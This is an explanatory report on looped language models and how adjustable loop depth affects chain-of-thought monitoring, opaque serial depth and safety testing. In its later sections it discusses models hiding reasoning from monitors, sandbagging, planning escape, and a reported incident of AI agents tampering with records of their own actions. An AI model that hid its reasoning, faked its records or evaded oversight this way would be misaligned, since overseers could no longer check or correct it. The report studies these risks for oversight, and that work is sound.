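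This adds little time because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Once it has fetched a layer's weights, it can use them for several loops at once. Sun and colleagues estimate that an eight-loop model of this kind performs about 27 operations per byte fetched, on a chip that could perform about 312. All loops share the first loop's keys and values for the whole text, and each later loop adds its own for only the most recent 64 tokens, which limits the size of the cache.

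The drawback is that each loop over a token builds on a neighbouring token's state instead of that token's own. The newest token also goes through only one pass before the model predicts the next one, because the earlier loops ran before that token existed.

*LoopCoder-v2* tests the design in coding models with 7 billion weights. The developers trained four versions from scratch, with one, two, three or four loops, on 18 trillion tokens each, and fine-tuned them all in the same way. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

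| Test | No loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

The developers explain the peak at two loops by weighing each loop's benefit against its drawback. The mismatch between neighbouring tokens is about equally large at every loop, while the useful change to the prediction is largest at the second. After that, successive updates partly reverse one another, and the attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step, become more alike. The drop from 64.4% to 27.6% is still surprisingly steep compared with the other tests, and each column comes from a single training run.

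Sun and colleagues found that the limit of two is partly due to this particular design. They trained models with about 0.6 billion weights on 6 billion tokens. Going from four loops to eight raised the loss of an ordinary parallel model from 2.925 to 2.937, but lowered the loss of a sequential one from 2.902 to 2.878. It also lowered the loss of their own parallel model, InfuseLoop, from 2.911 to 2.906. In InfuseLoop, each loop receives a weighted mix of the results that all shallower loops produced one step earlier, instead of only the result from the loop just below. A model with no loop had a loss of 2.994.

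At eight loops, InfuseLoop took 23.3% longer to generate text than the unlooped model. The sequential eight-loop model took about 7.7 times as long as InfuseLoop. InfuseLoop's loops added 87.5% to cache memory for a text of 512 tokens but only 5.5% for one of 8,192, because their short windows don't grow with the text. Parallel looping therefore adds little time, and little memory for long texts, but it makes each loop less useful. InfuseLoop also gained only 0.07 points of average accuracy from its last four loops.

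### Why large models use about two loops

Most of the looped models that companies released in 2026 run their shared layers two or three times. Several groups arrived at two independently, under different constraints:

- Nanbeige's developers, as described earlier, chose two loops as an efficiency trade-off.
- In *SMELT*, two loops gave a loss of 1.926, three gave 1.939 and four gave 1.936, compared with 1.945 without looping. Each added loop forced the model to become narrower to stay within its computation budget.
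- Gao and colleagues trained the Loopie models, with 6 and 20 billion weights, which repeat each layer before moving to the next. *SMELT* reports that they matched training time instead of arithmetic and also found two loops best.
- *LoopCoder-v2* peaked at two, with the mismatch between tokens as an added penalty.

The agreement is good evidence that two loops are the best choice when computation is limited, but weaker evidence about many loops. *SMELT* compared loop counts only at its second-smallest model size, with one run for each count, and used two loops everywhere else. *LoopCoder-v2* tested no more than four loops.

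Other results favour more loops. According to *SMELT*, the Parcae experiments by Prairie and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of weights, the best loop count rises as the training budget grows. But more loops also make a model more expensive to run, and the Parcae models are small. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for mixture-of-experts models with more than two loops and tests it at up to about 1.7 billion weights. Huginn remains the main example of a model built for dozens of loops, but its developers leave a comparison with conventional models of equal training compute to future work. It is therefore an open question whether many loops would be worth the extra compute in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The small-scale results suggest that the benefit of each added loop would fall sharply.

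A developer choosing a default number of loops has to justify the extra computation and delay for every token of every request, whereas an operator who already has an adjustable model may accept eight times the delay for a slightly better answer to one hard question.

### More loops or more written reasoning

You et al. fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same reasoning data, one without loops and others looped in the style of Ouro or Huginn. They then cut off the models' answers at lengths from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and measured accuracy on three years of AIME problems against the total computation per answer.

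Each doubling of computation raised the unlooped model's accuracy by 1.79 percentage points and the looped models' by 2.12 to 2.27. But the looped models' accuracy started so much lower that it remained below the unlooped model's throughout the range of computation the models shared. For these models, writing a longer answer was a better use of computation than running more loops.

TaH2, their model with selective looping, reversed the result, gaining 2.74 points per doubling with at most two passes per token. When You and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the unlooped model levelled off at 12.0%, while TaH2 reached 15.4% with the same computation. TaH2 also had an advantage in larger models, averaging 3.2 points at 4 billion weights and 2.4 points at 8 billion across a wider set of tests.

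Raising TaH2's maximum to eight passes increased its average lead over the unlooped model on ten benchmarks from 2.9 points to 4.8. The computation per token was only 2.37 times the unlooped model's, so most tokens stopped well before the eighth pass. High loop counts may therefore be worthwhile for a minority of tokens even if using them on every token is wasteful. All of these models acquired their loops in fine-tuning, and the results might differ for a model trained with loops from the start.

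Loops and written reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that fine-tuning its two-loop model to write out its reasoning raised the LiveCodeBench score from 35.4% to 62.3%. The developers say that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones, because written reasoning didn't help their unlooped model on these tasks. However, the scores they tabulate for this comparison are all from looped models. They show that a looped model can benefit greatly from written reasoning, but not that looping made the written reasoning more effective.

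## Measuring how much a model can compute between readable words

Written reasoning raises the scores of both looped and ordinary models. It also gives overseers something to read, and an ordinary transformer can't avoid producing it on hard enough problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based their case for monitoring on this fact in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Their argument assumes that a forward pass is shallow. Researchers have since looked for ways to measure how deep a pass is and how much a model can compute in one.

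### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A hidden chain of computation in an ordinary transformer can't be longer than the model is deep, because only written tokens return to the first layer. Suppose each layer can do one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A 60-layer model can then do at most 60 steps before it has to write a token. A 600-step calculation takes at least ten passes, so an intermediate result has to go through written text at least nine times. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, but the limit has the same form.

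Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory. They expect many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control, to require long planning. If the planning is too long for one pass through the model, some of it has to appear in the chain of thought. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words as humans do. Korbak and colleagues call these two claims together the externalized reasoning property.

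Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, though the thought is so short that they probably didn't need to write it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to write reasoning down from the necessity of doing so, and say it is unclear how much the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

A model that writes out its reasoning only from habit can stop without any change to its architecture, while a model that needs the text can't. A training penalty on long reasoning could weaken the habit, and so could the model's knowledge that someone is reading. Korbak (2025) said in a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, that models often failed to keep information out of their chains of thought even when instructed to. By September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety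 organisation, was saying that frontier models had reasonably strong control over theirs.

Even so, a model that needs to reason in text to complete a task only has to write down some of its reasoning. A model on a long programming job could write honest notes about the program while working out, within single passes, where to hide a flaw. In theory, the words could also carry a meaning that people can't decode. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* reports no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

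Some harmful acts need little reasoning. Subramani, in *GPT 6 Astra can do a lot of multi hop reasoning*, guesses that a model could deliberately underperform on a test with zero to three steps of reasoning, but would need many more to escape from its developer. However, Korbak argues that researchers sometimes overstate how unfaithful written reasoning is, because they test models on questions easy enough to answer without it.

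### Counting the steps: opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a rough guide to how much a model can compute in one pass, but layers differ between designs, and it isn't always clear what should count as one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a more exact measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

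They treat a model as a circuit, which is a network of small operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so operations that run side by side don't add to it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

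A model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of every input and its output would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any correct circuit, including one that follows the model's own arithmetic, gives an upper bound on the depth.

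Someone then has to mark some points, or nodes, in the computation as readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two readable nodes that doesn't pass through a third. In an ordinary chatbot the readable nodes are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text the model accepts. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes the whole computation far deeper but doesn't change the opaque serial depth.

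Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then sets any negative result to zero. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the four products in two rounds, and sets any negative result to zero. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
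- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products. The depth is 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, for a network that most people would describe as having three layers.

The same method gives much larger numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
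| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length. The input and output stages add 48, which brings the total to 4,490. Doubling the text length adds only 8 to the smallest model's depth and 20 to the largest's.

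COCONUT feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input. If nobody can read these states, the depth of computation between readable words is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of hidden steps. In a model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations, neither the model's size nor the length of its text limits this depth, because each stored item can build on earlier ones indefinitely.

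Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that calculates a bound in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. They used it to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than conventional ones. The evidence for this is thin. Their mixture-of-experts example has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also has fewer layers (28 compared with 48), and they measured it on a much shorter text.

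### Redwood's version and the effect of a loop

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a variant with a stricter rule about which nodes count as readable. A readable node has to output text, or something similar such as code, and the model must have learned to produce it by imitating human material. Under this rule, developers can't add new symbols that have no human meaning or retrain the model to encode some other kind of data in its words. COCONUT fails this test, and so does the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its hidden state forward alongside each written token.

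Redwood's gates are also more powerful than those in the original definition. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one can often replace several of the original gates. This lowers the depth figure for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same method.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives a rough formula:

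depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is how many numbers each hidden state contains, and context is the length of the text in tokens. Most of the depth comes from sums. Each layer has four steps that each add up roughly as many numbers as the width, which accounts for 4⌈log₂ width⌉. Attention also adds up contributions from every token in the text, which accounts for ⌈log₂ context⌉. The 17 covers the remaining operations, assuming the feed-forward step is four times as wide as the hidden state and each attention head handles about 128 numbers. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count, though it assumes every layer attends to the whole text and most of that model's layers don't.

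In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has a depth of (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Passes through all 60 layers | Layer applications | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5,160 |
| 2 | 120 | 10,320 |
| 16 | 960 | 82,560 |

Doubling the width would add 240 to the one-pass figure, and doubling the context would add 60. A second pass through all the layers would add 5,160, or 2,580 if only half of them loop.

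Redwood found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. With two passes, the example model's depth is well within this range and equals that of an unlooped model with 120 layers. With sixteen passes, its depth is almost five times 17,000. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, can already exceed 17,000. By the same formula, its depth on a text of 4,096 tokens is about 10,700 at 32 loops and 21,000 at 64.

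Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. Among open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. Redwood combines this with the growth in training compute, about fivefold a year, and estimates that depth would increase by about 22% a year if both trends continued. Depth would take three to four years to double at that rate, whereas running a model's whole stack of layers twice doubles it immediately.

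### What a depth figure leaves out

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on the length of a hidden chain of computation. It doesn't measure how much reasoning a model does. In Huginn's second training run, for example, the model learned not to use its incoming state, but a depth calculated from its architecture would still have risen with every loop.

Some designs score high for harmless reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has 61 layers, and each layer runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But the procedure handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no trained weights, so it can't do any reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its own definition. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case because its high depth comes from a form of attention that keeps a running memory of the text. Redwood finds this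 somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

Which nodes are treated as readable can matter more than the arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. Another test is whether the model does worse when its written reasoning is replaced with a paraphrase. If it does, it may have been relying on something in the wording that a human reader wouldn't notice, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower its performance.

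Redwood's rule doesn't require such tests. A chain of thought still counts as readable if it turns into gibberish during ordinary training. The rule was written this way so that developers can calculate the depth before they train the model, when they can still choose a different design. The drawback is that a model can have a low depth even if its chain of thought is incomprehensible.

The depth of a looped model is even harder to measure if its loops share a cache. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* considers a model that runs ten loops per token but keeps only five sets of cache entries. Loop 6 overwrites the entries from loop 1, so when the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 stored. A hidden chain can gain about five loops with every token, or about 5,000 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, even though no token goes through more than ten. Someone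 who multiplied the layers by the loop count would miss this chain, but would find it by following every path through the circuit.

### How long a task a model can do without writing

A more direct approach is to test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues did this in *Think Fast*, published in June 2026. Their tests cover mathematics, puzzles, programming and other skills, with estimates of how long each problem takes a person. They fit a curve to the model's success rate against these estimates and find the problem length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's no-CoT (chain of thought) time horizon.

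*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post by one of the researchers, reports that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the time horizon. If that held over a wider range, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long.

The post expresses little confidence in the exact figure, which comes from comparing open models, and warns of several confounders. Model size is probably one of them, since deeper models usually also have more weights, as in the Gemma 3 family. The figure also describes layers that each have their own weights. The post predicts that loops will lengthen the horizon more slowly because they reuse the same weights, but nobody has published a measurement.

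GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3 minutes, with an interval of about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* predicted that the best models' horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated the newer model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

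GPT-6 Astra clearly improved, but the tests were too easy to measure the improvement precisely. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone gave an implausible estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks with near-perfect scores gave 9 minutes instead. The scores themselves are easier to interpret. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 28% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and Astra solved 92%.

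The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many dependent steps it needs. Subramani asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question started from Einstein's birthplace, so that the model first had to identify the river there and then Belgrade, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated horizon.

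Depth alone doesn't explain Astra's lead. OpenAI's chief scientist says its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, but in the arithmetic tests reported with the cache-sharing argument, it could follow about seven times as many steps as GPT-4 without written reasoning. Astra may have used shortcuts on some of those problems, but on versions designed to prevent shortcuts, it still led every other model tested by a factor of about three. Subramani suspects that looping helps by letting a model return to its early layers to look up facts stored there. Better training could also have taught Astra to do more with the same depth, and the tests can't distinguish the two explanations.

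Some hidden computation is parallel. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to Astra's prompts raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens widen the forward pass but barely deepen it, so opaque serial depth would capture almost none of this gain.

### How much hidden depth is too much

In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger, a safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, proposed a threshold of 100,000 operations in a row. By his definition, an AI that can do more than this without the information passing through words does not primarily use text. For comparison, he notes that a human brain can perform that many in 100 seconds if a neuron takes a millisecond to fire.

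Roger's figure is in different units from the 82,560 for sixteen passes through the example model, so the two are not as close as they look. He counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, at four per layer. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 is about 400 operations, and sixteen passes through the 60-layer example model are 3,840. The example model would need more than 416 passes to exceed his figure, which is a depth of about 2.15 million by Redwood's formula.

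Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a limit of this kind offers little safety. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the circuit complexity experts he has asked consider a bound on depth useful only if it is very low. Irving calls a bound "fake" if it allows a depth in the hundreds between tokens. The post assumes he means hundreds of layers.

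The disagreement is partly about what the number is for. Roger wanted a definition precise enough for people to bet on, to help researchers choose what to work on, and he didn't present it as a safe limit. Irving's objection applies to anyone who uses it as one. Complexity theory partly supports Irving. It gives good reason to believe that very shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems, but those results describe how depth has to grow as problems get larger, so they don't imply that a model with a depth of 10,000 can't plan an escape.

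The experiments on hidden reasoning also suggest that Roger's threshold is too high. Astra went from a few minutes to perhaps half an hour at a depth far below that threshold. A model may not need to plan a whole escape in one pass. In a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the agents tampered with the records of their own actions. The post argues that a model only has to work out how to fake such records, because it could then do the rest of its thinking unmonitored. Its rough guess is that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to find a robust way to do this, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

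The post also cites Joey Yudelson's estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests. That estimate relies on the same uncertain relation between layers and time horizons, and also concerns separate layers rather than loops. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* expresses doubt that OpenAI or safety researchers have ever agreed on a clear limit.

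## Why a depth that can be changed after testing is a problem for oversight

A conventional model that has 120 layers in a safety test still has 120 layers when customers use it. Testers may not like what a model of that depth can do without writing anything down, but they can measure it, and added depth won't invalidate the result later. But the operator of an adjustable-depth model can run it for four loops during testing and 32 afterwards, and the test results would then apply only to the model at four loops.

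### Safety at different loop counts

Changing the depth of a conventional model usually severely damages its performance. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that took predictions from Qwen3-1.7B after three quarters of its layers. The model's score on 120 GSM8K problems fell from 73.3% to 0.8%, a drop so large that nobody would serve the model in that state by accident.

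Looped models keep working when their depth changes, so a change in their safety is easier to miss. Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro models 260 harmful requests at each loop count, discarded garbled answers and used another AI model to judge whether the rest gave real help. They also tested the models on the same GSM8K problems. The results are in percent.

| Model and measure | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
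|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, problems solved | 30.8 | 69.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, help with harmful requests | 62.2 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, problems solved | 51.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, help with harmful requests | 34.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

With two loops instead of four, the smaller model solved 89% as many problems but gave harmful help more than five times as often. A company that halved the loop count to save money and repeated only its quality tests would see a small loss of accuracy but miss the increase in harmful help. The larger model degraded much less at two loops. At one loop, it helped with a third of the harmful requests, and 96% of its answers to harmful requests were still coherent.

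The models could still recognise harm. A simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the smaller model's hidden state almost as well after one loop as after four. The later loops were evidently needed to turn that recognition into a refusal. Ouro's exit gate didn't help, because it stopped after about as many loops on harmful requests as on harmless ones.

Changing the safety training helped. After standard safety training, Huginn gave harmful help 19.4% of the time at some loop counts. When Azizi and colleagues did the safety training at random loop counts, the rate was at most 4% at every depth they tested from 1 to 32 loops, and the model lost no accuracy at full depth. Developers can therefore make refusals much less sensitive to depth, provided they know which depths operators will use.

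These experiments lowered the loop count, whereas overseers worry mainly about raising it. The Ouro models refused plain harmful requests more often with more loops, but *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them became less safe at higher loop counts when deliberately attacked.

Extra loops can also bring out abilities that a test with fewer loops misses. Huginn does no better than guessing on MMLU at four loops but beats chance at 32, so someone who tested it only at four would conclude that it couldn't do the exam. MMLU doesn't test dangerous abilities, and Huginn is too weak to have many, but a tester could miss dangerous abilities in a stronger model in the same way.

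### What a safety argument assumes about depth

Developers sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, with evidence for each step. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety case with two parts. The developer first shows that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and then that monitoring would detect any dangerous abilities that written reasoning adds.

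For an adjustable model, the evidence for the first part would cover only the loop counts tested. At a higher count, the model might do reasoning in its hidden states that it previously had to write down. The second part wouldn't make up for this, because a monitor can't read reasoning that never becomes text. This is an inference from how looped models work, and no experiment has yet shown a model gaining a dangerous ability this way.

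*Loss of Oversight*, a report published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in May 2026, describes the wider problem. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups for the report. They conclude that overseers depend on properties that today's models happen to have, such as reasoning in readable text, and that many of these properties are likely to erode. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen.

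Several of these are changes in architecture. A model could reason in hidden states, or store its memories as vectors, whereas current systems store text. It could also keep updating its weights between sessions, so that it gradually diverges from the model that testers examined. Adjustable depth has much the same effect as updating the weights but is harder to detect. An inspector could discover updated weights by comparing two copies of the model, but the weights are identical whether the model runs four loops or 32.

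The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace written reasoning. If it does, overseers will lose one of their strongest sources of information, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report. Looped models that still write a chain of thought are far from fully replacing written reasoning. Methods for reading hidden states aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss, and monitoring a model's actions alone gives only basic protection.

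In a post that reproduces the executive summary, Taylor says developers should state which properties their safety claims depend on, measure those properties repeatedly (including how much a model can do in a single forward pass), and forecast how they will change so that "safety arguments do not silently expire". Taylor also says developers should keep logs good enough to reconstruct an incident.

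The loop count would be easy to add to that list. The developer could state in the safety case the highest count it covers, and commit to new tests before exceeding it. UK AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some losses could go unnoticed.

### Tested at four loops, served at 32

Suppose a company trains a 60-layer model whose middle 20 layers loop, varying the loop count at random during training so that the model works at many depths. Outside evaluators test it at four loops and find that it can't plan anything complicated without writing the plan down. The company releases the model, and six months later it raises the loop count to 32 to improve the model's answers to hard questions.

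When 20 layers run 32 times instead of 4 and the other 40 run once each, the effective depth rises from 40 + (20 × 4) = 120 to 40 + (20 × 32) = 680. With the same width and context as the 60-layer example in the previous section, the opaque serial depth rises from about 10,300, which is ordinary for an open chain-of-thought model today, to about 58,500, which is more than three times as high as any that Redwood Research found.

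When the model's depth is increased after testing, its name and weights stay the same, and it still writes its reasoning in the same style. But a 1,000-token answer now involves 680,000 layer applications instead of 120,000, while a monitor has the same amount of text to read. *Why OpenAI's Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* uses a similar comparison to argue that it isn't enough to ask whether a model still has a chain of thought. As hidden computation grows, more of it happens between one written token and the next, so the text shows less of the process.

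Who could tell that the company had changed the setting? Access varies from case to case, but this would be typical:

| Party | Loop count in use | Written reasoning | Speed and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees it and can log it | Sees all of it | Sees both, and the computing cost |
| Outside evaluator | Knows it only if told | Depends on the agreement | Sees them during the tests |
| Customer of a hosted model | Knows it only if told | Often sees a summary | Sees both |
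| Someone running downloaded weights | Sets it | Sees all of it | Sees speed and pays for the computation |

If a second company hosts the weights, the original developer may not know the loop count either.

Speed is the customer's best clue that a model's depth has increased. If generation time grows in proportion to the number of layer applications, an answer that took 10 seconds at four loops would take about 57 at 32. Customers would complain, and one who could see the token count would work out that each token was taking much longer. But the company could use faster hardware, or offer the deeper setting as a "high effort" mode that customers expect to be slow. It could also reserve the extra loops for difficult tokens. If 5% of tokens got 32 loops and the rest got four, the average would be 148 layer applications per token, only 23% more than before. A customer could easily mistake a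 slowdown of that size for the effect of a busy server. Parallel looping adds little delay per loop, so it would make the added depth even harder to notice.

Price is a weaker clue because the company chooses what to charge. It can absorb a higher computing cost to win customers, or recover that cost elsewhere.

An evaluator could look for a change in depth by giving the model the same problems every few months with written reasoning switched off. A sudden jump in the scores would suggest that the model was computing more between tokens. Fine-tuning could have the same effect, though, so the scores alone wouldn't identify the cause. To be sure that the depth had changed, outsiders would need someone at the company to tell them the loop count. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside reviewers could check a company's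 depth figures by interviewing its employees, without seeing the architecture.

The company in this example is invented, and these estimates come from arithmetic, not from measurements of a real service. They suggest that customers would probably notice if a company raised the loop count on every token, but could easily miss a selective increase.

### Which depth to report

Suppose the company agrees to publish the model's depth after the change. If 5% of tokens get 32 loops and the model still works well at up to 64, the company could choose from four quite different figures for depth.

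| Figure | Loops | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|
| Typical token | 4 | 120 |
| Average | 5.4 | 148 |
| Highest in use | 32 | 680 |
| Highest at which the model works well | 64 | 1,320 |

The typical figure is useful for estimating costs, but neither it nor the average shows the tokens that matter for oversight. If a model needs a long run of hidden computation to work out a plan, it may need that run only once, and could then carry out the plan in ordinary short passes.

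Redwood Research considers the highest depth used in practice the most important figure to track. It says the spread of depths would also be informative, as would the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well. Its *Proposal* asks for the greatest depth among advanced models with "non-trivial usage", along with the depth of the models a company uses most. The usage condition prevents a single experiment at 1,000 loops from producing an alarming number, though what counts as trivial is open to argument. A setting that serves 5% of tokens is plainly not trivial, but a company might claim that a setting used for a few internal research jobs is, and those jobs could be among the riskiest.

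The highest depth in use may change after testing. A tester who wants results to remain valid next year needs to find the highest depth at which the model still works well, because an operator has little reason to go beyond it. The tester can do this by increasing the number of loops until the model's scores fall, but the answer depends on the test. Ouro 2.6B Thinking does best with four loops on OlympiadBench and three on AIME. Fine-tuning can also change the limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who would also count depths that a model could reach after a tiny amount of fine-tuning. That seems right, since an operator with the weights could do the fine-tuning after the tests, but it makes the limit harder to determine.

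Testing at more depths takes more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. For the invented model, running every test at both 4 and 32 loops would take 800 layer applications per token, nearly seven times as many as testing at 4 loops alone. Testing at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops would take 1,500, or 12.5 times as many. A developer could run the whole set of tests at the highest setting and a smaller sample at the others. Sampling the lower settings matters because Azizi and colleagues found the worst results at the lowest ones.

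### The incentive to add loops

To give customers a conventional model with 680 layers instead of 120, a company would have to train a new one. With layers of the same size, training would take more than five times as much computation per token, and the company would have to store more than five times as many weights. With the looped model, the company only has to change the number of times the loop runs. The extra computation is needed only when the model is used, and the company can limit it to the customers and questions that justify it.

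This is why *Why OpenAI's Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* calls looping a new knob. Even if a company uses only a little looping at first, competitors' gains may push it to use more. Such fears contributed to the alarm about Astra's design that Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* in September.

Greenblatt separates two worries. The first is that an existing model may already work at a much higher loop count, so its operator could raise the depth at once. The second is that a model may be useful only at a few loops, but its design may make it natural to train a far deeper successor. Inspecting the current model could settle the first worry, but not the second. Greenblatt says both would concern him much less if extra loops didn't improve performance much.

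So far, the evidence on performance is mostly reassuring. Benchmark gains flatten after the first few loops, every loop adds delay, and most large looped models use two or three loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that loop counts have fallen as models have grown, from about 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in the 20-billion-parameter Loopie. It gives this as a reason to worry less about a race to hundreds of loops, while acknowledging uncertainty.

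The fall in loop counts is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers chose those counts as defaults for every token, with training costs in mind, not as the highest setting for a customer who will wait several minutes for a better answer. Selective looping also makes high loop counts practical for the few tokens that benefit. It's also unclear whether hidden reasoning levels off at the same point as benchmark scores. A model that can write out its work may gain little from more loops on a mathematics test, because it could already do the extra steps in text. Without the text, the same loops might help more. The post lists the effect of each added loop on reasoning without text as an open question.

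A few loops are enough to create this danger. A company that went from two passes through a whole model to four would double the model's depth in a day, a change that takes years at the pace conventional models are getting deeper.

Developers also have reasons to limit depth. They use written reasoning to find faults in their own models, and OpenAI reportedly limited looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that companies might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, though it calls this one consideration among many. A company may find it much harder to turn down a large gain in capability that a rival is already selling.

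### Looped models and conventional models of equal depth

Some people think the alarm about looping is misplaced. Raschka set out to "debunk" the hype about Astra by pointing out that looping just reuses layers. The post on Astra's architecture endorses a similar argument from a writer known as thebes. According to this argument, a 32-layer model that runs twice and a 64-layer model that runs once both perform 64 layer applications before they have to write a token, so people who don't object to the 64-layer model have no reason to object to the looped one.

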